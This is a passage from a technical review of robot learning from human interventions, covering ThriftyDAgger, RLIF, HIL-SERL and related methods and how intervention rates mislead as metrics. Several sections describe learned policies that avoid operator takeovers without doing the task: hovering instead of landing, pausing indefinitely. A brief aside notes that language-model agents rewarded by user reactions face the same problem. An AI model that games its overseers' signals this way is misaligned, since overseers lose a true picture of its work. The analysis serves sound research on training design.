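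The amounts of human data were closer in a test with a real surgical robot, which had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after 27 interventions, and the HG-DAgger policy succeeded in 10 of 15 after 31. Behavioural cloning never succeeded. Two extra successes in 15 attempts are too few to show which interactive method was better.

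### Three robots and a card game

The case for robot-gating is stronger when one person has several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots doing the peg task. In the robot-gated conditions, the participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously instead. Each condition lasted 350 time steps.

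| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks completed by the robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent driving | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with HG-DAgger, and the participants drove for less time. The difference in attention was larger than the difference in driving time, because HG-DAgger required the participants' attention for all 793 seconds. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and were annoyed by SafeDAgger's repeated requests for help in very similar situations.

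Even so, participants controlled a robot for 179 of the 350 steps with ThriftyDAgger, or about half the time. At that rate, six robots would keep one person fully occupied. If robots ask for help, nobody has to watch them, but one person can supervise a large fleet only if each robot rarely needs help.

### An intervention rate that engineers can set

Under a human gate, the intervention rate depends on the policy and on the operator's judgement. With ThriftyDAgger, it also depends on the budget, α_h. An engineer who cuts the budget from 1% to 0.5% will receive fewer requests from the same policy. The number of requests can also understate the policy's progress. As estimated risks fall, the quantile rule lowers the threshold, so requests decline less than the risk does.

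The peg experiment shows how misleading the rate can be. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes with a person available to intervene. Their main results include interventions only from successful episodes, but an appendix gives the totals. The third column is calculated from those totals.

| Method | Interventions per successful episode | Interventions per episode, all episodes | Aided successes out of 20 |
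|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 4.05 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.73 | 1.50 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.15 | 1.15 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1.35 | 1.35 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.33 | 0.60 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 1.39 | 1.50 | 18 |

The version without novelty detection had by far the lowest intervention rate, at 0.33 per successful episode. This was a quarter of the full method's rate, but it was low because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have. With a person standing by, this version failed in eight of the 20 episodes, while the full method never failed. Working alone, it succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts, compared with 73 for the full method.

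Leaving out failed episodes makes this version look even better. The eight failures contained about two thirds of its interventions, and including them nearly doubles its intervention rate. When a method asks for help too late, many of its interventions happen in episodes that fail anyway, so leaving out those episodes lowers its count. In training, only about 187 of SafeDAgger's 334 interventions happened in successful episodes.

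The intervention rate is also unreliable for comparing the two methods that never failed with help, because it would rank the weaker policy first. The ThriftyDAgger policy performed better without help than the HG-DAgger policy but had more interventions per episode, because the robot chose when to involve the operator in ThriftyDAgger, while the operator chose when to intervene in HG-DAgger.

Comparing success with and without help gives a better idea of whether the requests were useful. SafeDAgger's policy succeeded 24% of the time alone and 85% with help, so its many requests did prevent failures. LazyDAgger's policy succeeded 48% of the time alone and only 55% with help, although it asked for help more than once per episode. These figures are rough because each method had only 20 aided episodes. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

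### Return on human effort

A fleet operator might prefer a single number that combines what the robots achieve with the help they use. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed return on human effort for fleets in which several people help many robots that share one policy. It is the expected value of

(M/N) × R / (1 + H),

where M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, R is the total reward the fleet earns and H is the total time people spend helping. The 1 prevents division by zero. In the experiments, R is the number of completed tasks and H is in hundreds of time steps.

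Fleet-DAgger assigns people to robots by priority. Under the researchers' preferred rule, people first reset robots that cannot continue, such as those that have fallen over, then help those most uncertain about what to do, and then those at greatest risk of needing a reset. Early in training, however, people leave stuck robots idle so that they can spend their time demonstrating the task.

Hoque and colleagues tested this rule on 100 simulated robots, with ten trained programs acting as supervisors in place of people. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four and turning a cube in a robot hand. The rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. It also came first in a test with four real robot arms and two people, but by a small margin. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a poorer guide with real people, who may choose any of several equally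 good actions. Networks trained on those choices disagree even when the robot needs no help, a weakness that ThriftyDAgger's novelty measure shares.

Return on human effort is a ratio, so it can rise while the fleet achieves less. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks using 20,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 600/201, or about 0.30. If they complete only 400 tasks using 10,000 steps, the return rises to about 0.40. In the experiments on the cube task, a rule that considered only uncertainty had a much higher return early on than the full rule because it had used hardly any human time, although its robots had completed very few tasks.

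A high return also doesn't guarantee that the policy has learned more. After training, the researchers ran the fleets for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors could reset robots but not drive them. The policy trained with the preferred rule completed the cube task about 6,030 times, while the one trained with random assignment of help completed it about 7,360 times. On the two walking tasks, the preferred rule did better than random assignment.

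The measure also counts a hundred one-step interventions the same as one hundred-step intervention, because the fleet model assumes that people can move between robots instantly. The burden formula from the ThriftyDAgger work instead emphasizes switching. Where switching is slow, H should include the time it takes.

### Alarms and rewinding

The robot's method of detecting failure also affects the intervention rate. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts the robot's camera images into numerical features and calculates how closely the current attempt so far matches each demonstration in the training data. If the best match is poor compared with those of past successes, the robot joins a queue for the next free operator.

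By then, the operator may be unable to finish the task, for example if a mug has fallen off its holder and landed on its side. ARMADA therefore moves the robot back to where it was when the mismatch was last at most a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the objects back. The operator then demonstrates the difficult step from a position that the policy can reach by itself.

Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. In the first round, ARMADA needed more human intervention than Sirius because of the rewinding. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Its success rate rose by an average of 25.9%, more than four times the improvement with Sirius.

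ARMADA had a higher intervention rate than Sirius in the first round, so anyone judging the systems by that rate would have chosen Sirius. The size of the later fall can also mislead, because ARMADA had further to fall. The improvement in success is better evidence that the extra help was worthwhile. The policies improved noticeably less when Yu and colleagues removed the rewinding.

False alarms limit how low the rate of help requests can go. The detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over the four tasks, but in one comparison on the mug task it missed 22% of failed attempts and raised an alarm in 18% of successful ones. At that false-alarm rate, a robot that never failed would still call for help in about one attempt in six. The detector can mistake a slow attempt for a failed one, and it reacts only once an attempt has begun to go wrong.

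### Tying the threshold to performance

If a fixed threshold or budget makes the rate hard to interpret, engineers can let the threshold change as the policy improves. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that perform many tasks. The system uses the intervention share on each task as a proxy for how good the policy is. When the share falls, the system becomes more tolerant of unfamiliar situations and raises fewer alarms.

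This creates a feedback loop. If operators intervene less because they are tired or have become more lenient, the system will also ask them to look less often, and the intervention share may fall again. People couldn't detect this from the intervention share alone, but Liu and colleagues also measured success with and without help, and both measures supported their system. Success with help stayed above 95%, and success without help improved by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots.

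*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the engineer choose a performance target and adjusts its threshold to meet it. The target can be a minimum success rate for the robot and teacher together, a sensitivity (the share of the robot's would-be mistakes that lead to a request), or a specificity (the share of its correct plans that it carries out without asking).

To do this, the system has to know whether the robot would have been right. When the robot is unsure, it shows the teacher its plan, such as where it will pick up an object and put it down. The teacher approves the plan or demonstrates a better one, and that answer shows whether the request was necessary. An ordinary takeover doesn't show this, because the teacher steps in before the robot can finish. The approach suits robots that choose among ready-made skills such as grasping and placing, because a teacher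 couldn't review the plans of a robot that makes many decisions a second.

The teacher still doesn't see the plans the robot carries out without asking. The system therefore makes some requests at random, and estimates the outcomes the teacher hasn't judged from the relationship between uncertainty and failure in those the teacher has. Luijkx and colleagues tested this with a program that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With a target sensitivity of 90%, the system caught 89.9% of the mistakes. Without the estimated outcomes, it caught only 62.8%. Most of its evidence then came from cases where it had been uncertain, so it set the threshold for asking too high.

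When the target was a minimum success rate, the system asked often at first and less as the learner improved. A falling request rate suggests that the learner is improving, because the system is holding the combined success rate at or above a fixed level. This inference depends on the teacher always being right, which the method assumes in this mode. The rate also can't fall below the share of random requests, which was 10% in the digit experiment and 20% on the robots.

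The number of requests is a poor measure of the teacher's work because some requests take longer to answer than others. In a real assembly task, where a robot arm inserted bolts into a model engine, the teacher took an average of 3.7 seconds to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to demonstrate a better one. Relabeling a wrong plan as the correct response to a different command took 7.5 seconds. For example, if the robot was about to pick up the red bolt instead of the yellow one, the teacher could relabel the plan as an example of how to pick up the red bolt.

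An approval took about 37 seconds and a new demonstration about 40, including the time for the robot to move and for someone to reset the scene. Relabelling took about 8 seconds, because the robot didn't have to carry out the relabelled plan. In simulation, ASkDAgger had a clear advantage if new demonstrations accounted for most of the human effort. If all three kinds of feedback took the same effort, it needed more effort to train than the other methods, although it still did better with objects that the training commands had never mentioned.

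## Learning from the moment of takeover

The methods described so far train mainly on what the operator does after an intervention begins, whether the operator or the robot started it. Those actions may be poor examples. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have learned to avoid that situation. People often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well, so the timing of a takeover can be better training data than the actions that follow.

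### Predicting disengagements

LaND, the sidewalk system of Kahn and colleagues, learns to avoid takeovers by predicting them. A neural network receives the current camera image and a planned sequence of H steering commands. For each step of the plan, it predicts the probability that the operator will have switched off the autonomy. A planner then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost:

C = Σ [ d̂(t+h) + α‖a(t+h) − g‖² ], summed over h = 0, …, H − 1.

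Here d̂(t+h) is the predicted probability of disengagement h steps from now, a(t+h) is the steering command at that step, g is the heading towards the destination, and α sets how much the destination matters. The robot carries out the first command of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again. The test route had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0, and the planner minimised only predicted disengagements.

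The training data came from the 17.4-kilometre log described earlier, with its 1,926 disengagements. The operator disengaged the autonomy when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway. With one data point every half metre, only about one in 18 marks a disengagement, so Kahn and colleagues made half the sequences in each training batch end in a disengagement. They also extended these sequences with random commands and labelled every step after the takeover as disengaged. If the network predicts perfectly, a takeover at the second of ten steps adds nine to the cost and a takeover at the last step adds one, so the planner chooses a later takeover when it can't avoid one.

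On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, LaND averaged 87.5 metres per disengagement and behavioural cloning averaged 13.4 metres, or roughly 26 disengagements against 170. Cloning was a weak baseline here because it copied the robot's own earlier driving, excluding the stretches within two metres of a disengagement, rather than a skilled person's driving.

Another competing method used reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The robot received −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise, and managed only 2.0 metres. Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce the original version of this method exactly, so the poor result may be due more to the algorithm than to the reward. It still shows that a record of takeovers is not enough without a suitable learning method.

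Kahn and colleagues also tested whether LaND improves with further training. They ran it on another 1.3 kilometres of pavement, trained it further on the new data and ran it again on the same stretch. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. Because both runs covered the same route, the robot may have learned that route's awkward spots rather than how to navigate better in general. The sample is also small, with about 13 disengagements before the extra training and six after.

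LaND trains a robot to avoid disengagements and also measures its performance by how rarely they happen. A better score shows that the robot does less of what its operator objects to. On a pavement, avoiding what the operator objects to is nearly the whole task, partly because the robot controls only its heading. A robot that could also choose to stop could easily avoid disengagements by staying still.

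### Treating uninterrupted behaviour as good enough

In most steps of a log, the operator did nothing. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), treat those steps as approval. They assume that the operator considers some state-action pairs good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays within that set, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The robot can act differently from how the operator would, so long as the operator tolerates what it does.

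The method, Expert Intervention Learning, sorts the steps of each run into good-enough steps, bad steps just before the takeover, and corrections. It then learns a score Q(s, a), where a lower score is better, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. Each kind of step has its own loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s, a))
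- for a correction, the sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

B is a threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. A good-enough action incurs no loss whether it scores −0.4 or −3, because the operator's inaction shows only that the action was acceptable. A correction is more informative, since the operator's action should score better than every alternative in that state.

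The first two losses use only the timing of takeovers, so the method can also learn from an emergency stop with no correction afterwards. Spencer and colleagues prove that this timing is enough to find a policy that matches the good and bad labels nearly as well as possible. The guarantee concerns what the operator tolerates, so it extends to success at the task only if the operator doesn't tolerate failure.

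They also prove that a policy trained only to copy corrections, as in HG-DAgger, can recover perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery. For example, a car could keep drifting towards the wall and steering away at the last moment.

The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short paths at every step. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car plans 15 steps ahead and so commits to a bad position well before it gets there. In simulation, the method learned faster than HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioural cloning, whether they counted only the expert's steps or all steps.

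The results with a real car and a human operator are less one-sided. The table covers a sharp right turn, and the last two columns describe each policy after 24 rounds of training.

| | Operator's steps before collision-free driving | All steps before collision-free driving | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | not reached in 1,680 | not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
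| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner and with less help than the other method. But it trains mostly on abrupt recoveries, and its car weaved from side to side. The other method drove more smoothly because it also learned from the calm stretches when the operator did not intervene.

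How well this approach works depends on how readily the operator steps in. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied the expert's threshold for intervening and found that a moderate one worked best. An expert who took over too eagerly prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, and one who hardly ever took over gave it almost nothing to learn from.

The expert's consistency also matters. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, added a racing game in which a trained program served as the expert. The program often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good ones bad. The learner improved quickly at first and then stopped improving.

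### Takeovers as a reward

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, doesn't need a fixed window of bad steps before each takeover. Luo and colleagues train the robot as follows:

1. The dataset starts with a few demonstrations, and every step in them has a reward of 0.
2. The current policy runs while an operator watches and intervenes as they see fit.
3. The system adds the rewards described earlier: −1 for the policy's last action before each takeover and 0 for everything else, including the operator's own actions.
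4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats from the second step.

The algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, such as the operator's. It estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. (This Q is higher for better actions, unlike the score of Spencer and colleagues.)

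Discounting assigns part of the penalty for a takeover to earlier actions, with less going to those further back. If we ignore later takeovers and set γ = 0.99, the last action before a takeover has a value of −1. An action 20 steps earlier that always leads to the same takeover has a value of −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. If it leads to a takeover only half the time, its value is about −0.41. The algorithm can therefore learn from experience which early actions were harmful.

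RLIF treats the operator's actions as examples of what can happen, not as behaviour to copy. If braking hard at the last moment tends to lead to another takeover, that action loses value, as any other would. This is how RLIF could produce a policy better than its operator.

### Good timing from a poor driver

Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF on simulated robots with trained programs as experts. To decide when an expert takes over, they separate the ability to act from the ability to judge. The expert acts according to one policy, π_exp, and judges actions with a reference value function, Q_ref, which belongs to another policy, π_ref. If π is the learner's policy, the probability of a takeover in state s is

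- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise.

δ is the expert's tolerance: the expert accepts an action that is worse than their own by up to δ. β is the expert's reliability. At 0.95, the expert overlooks one in 20 actions that deserve a takeover and steps in needlessly at one in 20 that don't. At 0.5, the timing would carry no information.

The table compares this value-based timing with takeovers at random moments, for a two-legged walker and for a robot hand that turns a pen. A score of 100 on the walker matches a strong reference policy, and the figures for the pen are success rates.

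| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | about 110% | 108.99 | 106.51 | 53.55 |
| Walker | about 70% | 99.66 | 75.62 | 44.75 |
| Walker | about 20% | 102.85 | 19.11 | 11.94 |
| Pen | about 90% | 88.47 | 42.87 | 73.47 |
| Pen | about 40% | 80.87 | 34.13 | 60.00 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.04 | 28.33 | 28.53 |

With the 20% expert, well-timed takeovers produced a walker about five times as good as the expert, while randomly timed ones produced a walker no better than the expert. With the strongest expert, timing hardly mattered for the walker, probably because only the learner's actions can receive the −1. Even random takeovers therefore steer the learner towards the expert's actions, which helps if the expert is good. For the pen, though, random timing halved the success rate even with a 90% expert.

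HG-DAgger's low score with the strongest walker expert seems to come from too little expert data. When Luo and colleagues gave that expert control at random for 85% of steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.70, slightly more than RLIF. With the 20% expert, the same change raised its score only to 19.66. Copying the expert is reasonable when the expert is good and has control for much of the time. RLIF's advantage is clearest when the expert performs the task poorly but is good at judging when to take over.

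The experts in this table judged very well indeed. A further experiment on the walker varied the quality of the policy behind Q_ref:

| Level of the policy behind Q_ref | Expert who acts at 110% | Expert who acts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.90 | 33.55 |
| 60% | 85.91 | 66.80 |
| 110% | 108.99 | 102.85 |

The bottom row matches the main results, so the 20% expert in those results walked poorly, but its takeovers were timed using an excellent value function. With a poor value function, the score fell from 102.85 to 33.55. RLIF doesn't need a task reward, but in these simulations the takeovers conveyed task knowledge already contained in the value function.

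A human operator has to supply that knowledge in person. Luo and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that learned from camera images, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse. In the first task, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm reached 100% success after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and pauses. In the second, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it reached 95% after seven rounds.

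Each rate comes from 20 trials, and the operator was an expert user. Still, the researchers judged these policies by whether the peg was in the hole or the cloth lay open, not by how rarely the operator stepped in, so the results are independent evidence that policies can learn a task from takeovers.

### What the performance bound establishes

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. Let V be the total discounted task reward that a policy can expect. V* is the value of the best possible policy, and V_ref and V_exp are the values of the reference policy and the expert. For a policy π̃ that maximises the takeover reward,

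V* − V(π̃) ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

The learned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the smaller of the reference's and the expert's shortfalls, plus an allowance for the expert's tolerance. ε is the share of states in which the learned policy acts differently from the expert or from the reference, whichever share is larger. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small losses add up over time, and it equals 100 when γ = 0.99.

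Their corresponding bound for DAgger has no reference policy to fall back on:

V* − V(π̃) ≤ V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ).

Suppose the best possible policy is worth 100, the reference 90 and the expert 20, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The allowance is then 5, and the bounds are 15 for RLIF and 85 for DAgger. This argument for RLIF's advantage has two weaknesses.

Comparing the two bounds can't show that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, for two reasons. First, both bounds are upper limits, so two methods with limits of 15 and 85 could have actual shortfalls of 14 and 3. Luo and colleagues give a one-state example to show that the bounds are tight, meaning that the shortfall can be as large as they allow. The example contains an easily repaired sign error, but even a correct example would not show that the shortfall reaches its limit on other problems. Second, the bound labelled "DAgger" applies,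 like the other bound, to a policy that maximises the takeover reward, not to one trained by copying an expert's actions.

Second, the theorem excludes the example because it assumes that the expert's own policy would not prompt a takeover. Under the rule in the proof, each of the expert's actions must then be within δ of the reference's action, as measured by Q_ref. Over time, the expert can fall short of the reference by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. With a reference worth 90, the expert would have to be worth at least 80 rather than 20, and the second bound would drop from 85 to 25 or less. The theorem is therefore of little use for understanding a bad driver with good judgement, which is the case where RLIF did best in the experiments.

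Treating uninterrupted actions as good relies on an assumption about when the expert takes over. In every state, the expert must be more likely to take over when the policy's action is worse than the reference's by more than δ. A policy that minimises takeovers then has to choose nearly as well as the reference in every state. This no longer holds if the expert watches only for collisions, because a policy can then avoid takeovers just by not colliding.

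Even an expert who follows the rule exactly can miss a complete failure. Suppose a robot can pause without harm and finish its task later. With γ = 0.99, pausing for one step reduces the value of success by 1%. In practice, Luo and colleagues used a relative version of the rule, in which the expert usually stepped in if the policy's action was worth less than about 97% of the expert's. A pause is worth 99%, so it passes at every step, and the robot could pause forever without giving this expert a reason to take over. Real operators may be better at catching this, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls rather than in response to a single poor action.

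### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this kind of failure with a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor stops the lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and RLIF learned to stay in the air.

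Their analysis describes each policy by how often, in the long run, it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible frequencies form a many-sided shape called a polytope. The expected number of takeovers is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest expected takeovers occupy one face of the polytope, or just an edge or a corner. Only the best policy is left in this group if the supervisor objects to every departure from it. But if the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, the group includes nearly all policies, even ones that never attempt the task.

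RLIF has little basis for choosing among policies that avoid takeovers. Its learning algorithm includes a small bonus for varied behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as this bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF becomes equivalent to learning with a reward of zero everywhere, restricted to policies that avoid takeovers. Among those policies, it selects the one with the most varied behaviour, whether or not that completes the task.

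Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning penalises takeovers and, to keep the robot close to its earlier training, also penalises departures from a prior policy, such as one trained by behavioural cloning. If the prior policy tries to land but does so badly, the second penalty encourages the learner to keep trying to land. The method landed the craft and improved on the prior policy under both strict and lenient supervisors, whereas RLIF did well only when the supervisor's stops were highly informative. However, the proof of improvement covers only the number of takeovers, and better task performance still depends on a prior policy that contains useful information about the task.

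These tests used only emergency stops. In Luo and colleagues' robot experiments, the data also included demonstrations and the operator's corrections, which may have guided the learner towards the task even though it received no reward for finishing. Without those data, the lunar lander is a harder test of RLIF than the peg task.

An operator may also leave bad behaviour alone on purpose. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a protocol for operators who train real robots. After three to five episodes with full help, the operator should not intervene when the robot first goes badly off course, for example by moving away from the bin it should reach. The operator steps in earlier only after the robot has made the same severe mistake twice in the same place. This lets the robot explore, but a method that counts uninterrupted steps as good enough would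 treat the first mistake as acceptable. A similar ambiguity arises when developers reward language-model agents according to users' reactions, because a user who doesn't complain may not have checked the work.

### Inconsistent timing

Operators who try to step in at the right moment may not do so consistently. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of their takeovers differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds across viewings of the same video. For comparison, an episode of the peg task lasted at most five seconds.

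Discounting helps when the operator's delay is constant, because the penalty still reaches earlier actions. Inconsistent takeovers are harder to handle. If the operator takes over in half of the runs that pass through a state, an ordinary value function learns the average, which doesn't distinguish a fairly bad state from one that is sometimes disastrous.

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the whole range of possible future rewards. When the robot explores, it samples several actions and takes the one whose worst outcomes are least bad. They report a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. Their robot also gets +10 for completing the task, so this result doesn't show how well the method would learn from takeovers alone.

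### Predicting takeovers with a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. LaND's predictor is a world model that forecasts only disengagements. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system with a broader world model for a robot hand with 16 joints.

The hand starts with a policy trained by behavioural cloning on 15 to 30 demonstrations per task. That policy stays fixed, and a second network learns small adjustments to its actions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, so the log records who was in control at every step.

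From the current state and action, the world model predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. The system combines these predictions into a score for the action:

J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u.

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ is the probability that the episode ends, p̂ is the probability of operator control, and u is the disagreement among five networks that predict the next state. Training adjusts the policy to increase both J and the usual estimate of long-term value. When u is high, J gets less weight because the prediction may be wrong.

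Unlike RLIF, WHIRL keeps takeovers out of the reward. Yin and colleagues argue that p̂ predicts an operator's behaviour, which reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If p̂ were part of the reward, those habits would affect the estimated value of every earlier action. In WHIRL, p̂ affects only the choice of actions, and setting its weight to zero removes its influence. This protects the value estimates, but the operator's habits can still make the policy too cautious, because it gives up some task value to avoid predicted takeovers.

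The researchers tested four methods on a real hand. All of them ran with the pedal disabled, so the figures are autonomous successes.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Reinforcement learning without takeovers | Reinforcement learning with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
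| Pull open a drawer | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Adding takeovers to ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no difference, with 93 successes in 130 attempts compared with 95 without them. WHIRL succeeded 122 times. It also reduced the operator's workload during training, most of all on the drawer task. There, the intervention share over the last five episodes was 1.8% with WHIRL, 84% lower than the 11.3% for reinforcement learning with takeovers but no world model.

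It is less clear how much of the improvement came from predicting takeovers, because the world model also helps the system estimate long-term value. When Yin and colleagues switched off the takeover term on two tasks, the intervention share took longer to approach zero. They did not report success rates for that version, so there is evidence that the takeover term reduces the operator's workload, but not yet that it caused the extra successes.

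The experiment had one operator and one training run for each method on each task. The operator knew which method was running, but a fixed rule limited bias by allowing a takeover only if the hand was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object, or was losing its grip. A hand that hovered motionless above the cube would never prompt a takeover under that rule, so the robot needed the separate reward for completing the task. The predictor learns one operator's threshold for stepping in, and Yin and colleagues warn that it may need recalibration for someone much more or less cautious.

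## Reinforcement learning with interventions and a separate test of success

A robot that learns only to avoid takeovers may also learn to avoid the task. Engineers can prevent this by rewarding the robot for finishing the task and using interventions only to help it succeed. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a system called HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). The paper came out a year after RLIF and has the same lead researcher.

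### How HIL-SERL uses an intervention

The reward comes from a success classifier, a neural network that predicts from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot gets a reward (taken here as 1) when the classifier detects success, and 0 otherwise. A takeover changes what the robot does next but doesn't itself add or subtract reward, whereas in RLIF the robot loses a point for a takeover.

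Training has five steps:

1. The operator drives the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the engineers train the classifier on them.
2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The policy runs on the robot, and the operator intervenes when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from.
4. The system stores every step in a second buffer, and also copies the operator's steps into the demonstration buffer. The policy's own steps go only into the second buffer.
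5. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from each buffer and updates the policy while the robot keeps working.

Storing corrections twice gives them extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the second buffer holds 30,000, the algorithm draws each correction 11 times as often as one of the policy's own steps. Intervention-weighted regression uses a similar split, but there the extra weight makes the policy copy the operator more closely. HIL-SERL, like RLIF, uses all these steps to estimate Q(s, a), the value of each action, and trains the policy to choose high-value actions whether or not they resemble the operator's.

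### How a long rescue can inflate the estimates

Luo and colleagues advise operators to avoid repeatedly making long interventions that end in success. Such interventions lead the algorithm to overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable.

A likely reason is how the algorithm calculates its targets. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The action a′ is the one the policy would choose in s′, even if the operator acted there instead.

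Suppose the policy knocks a memory card out of line with its slot, and the operator takes over and inserts the card 30 steps later. With γ = 0.97, the operator's first action has a value of 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40. If the policy would always fail from that position, its own action there should have a value of 0. But the data contain no such failure, because the operator prevented it. The network has to extrapolate, and the closest example is the operator's successful action. If the network estimates 0.3, the action that knocked the card out of line gets a target of about 0.29 instead of 0, and training does little to discourage that action.

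A short correction is less likely to cause this problem, because the policy has to continue alone after the operator hands back control. If the policy then fails, the algorithm gets the evidence it lacked.

### Seven tasks

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on seven tasks. They split two of these, fitting parts to a computer motherboard and assembling an IKEA shelf, into subtasks with a separate policy for each, making 12 policies in total. They measured each policy's success rate over 100 trials. Cycle time is how long the robot takes to complete the task.

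| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Cycle time, imitation | Cycle time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard: insert memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Motherboard: fit solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Motherboard: pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Motherboard: clip cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
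| Shelf: first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 100% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Shelf: second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 100% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Shelf: top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
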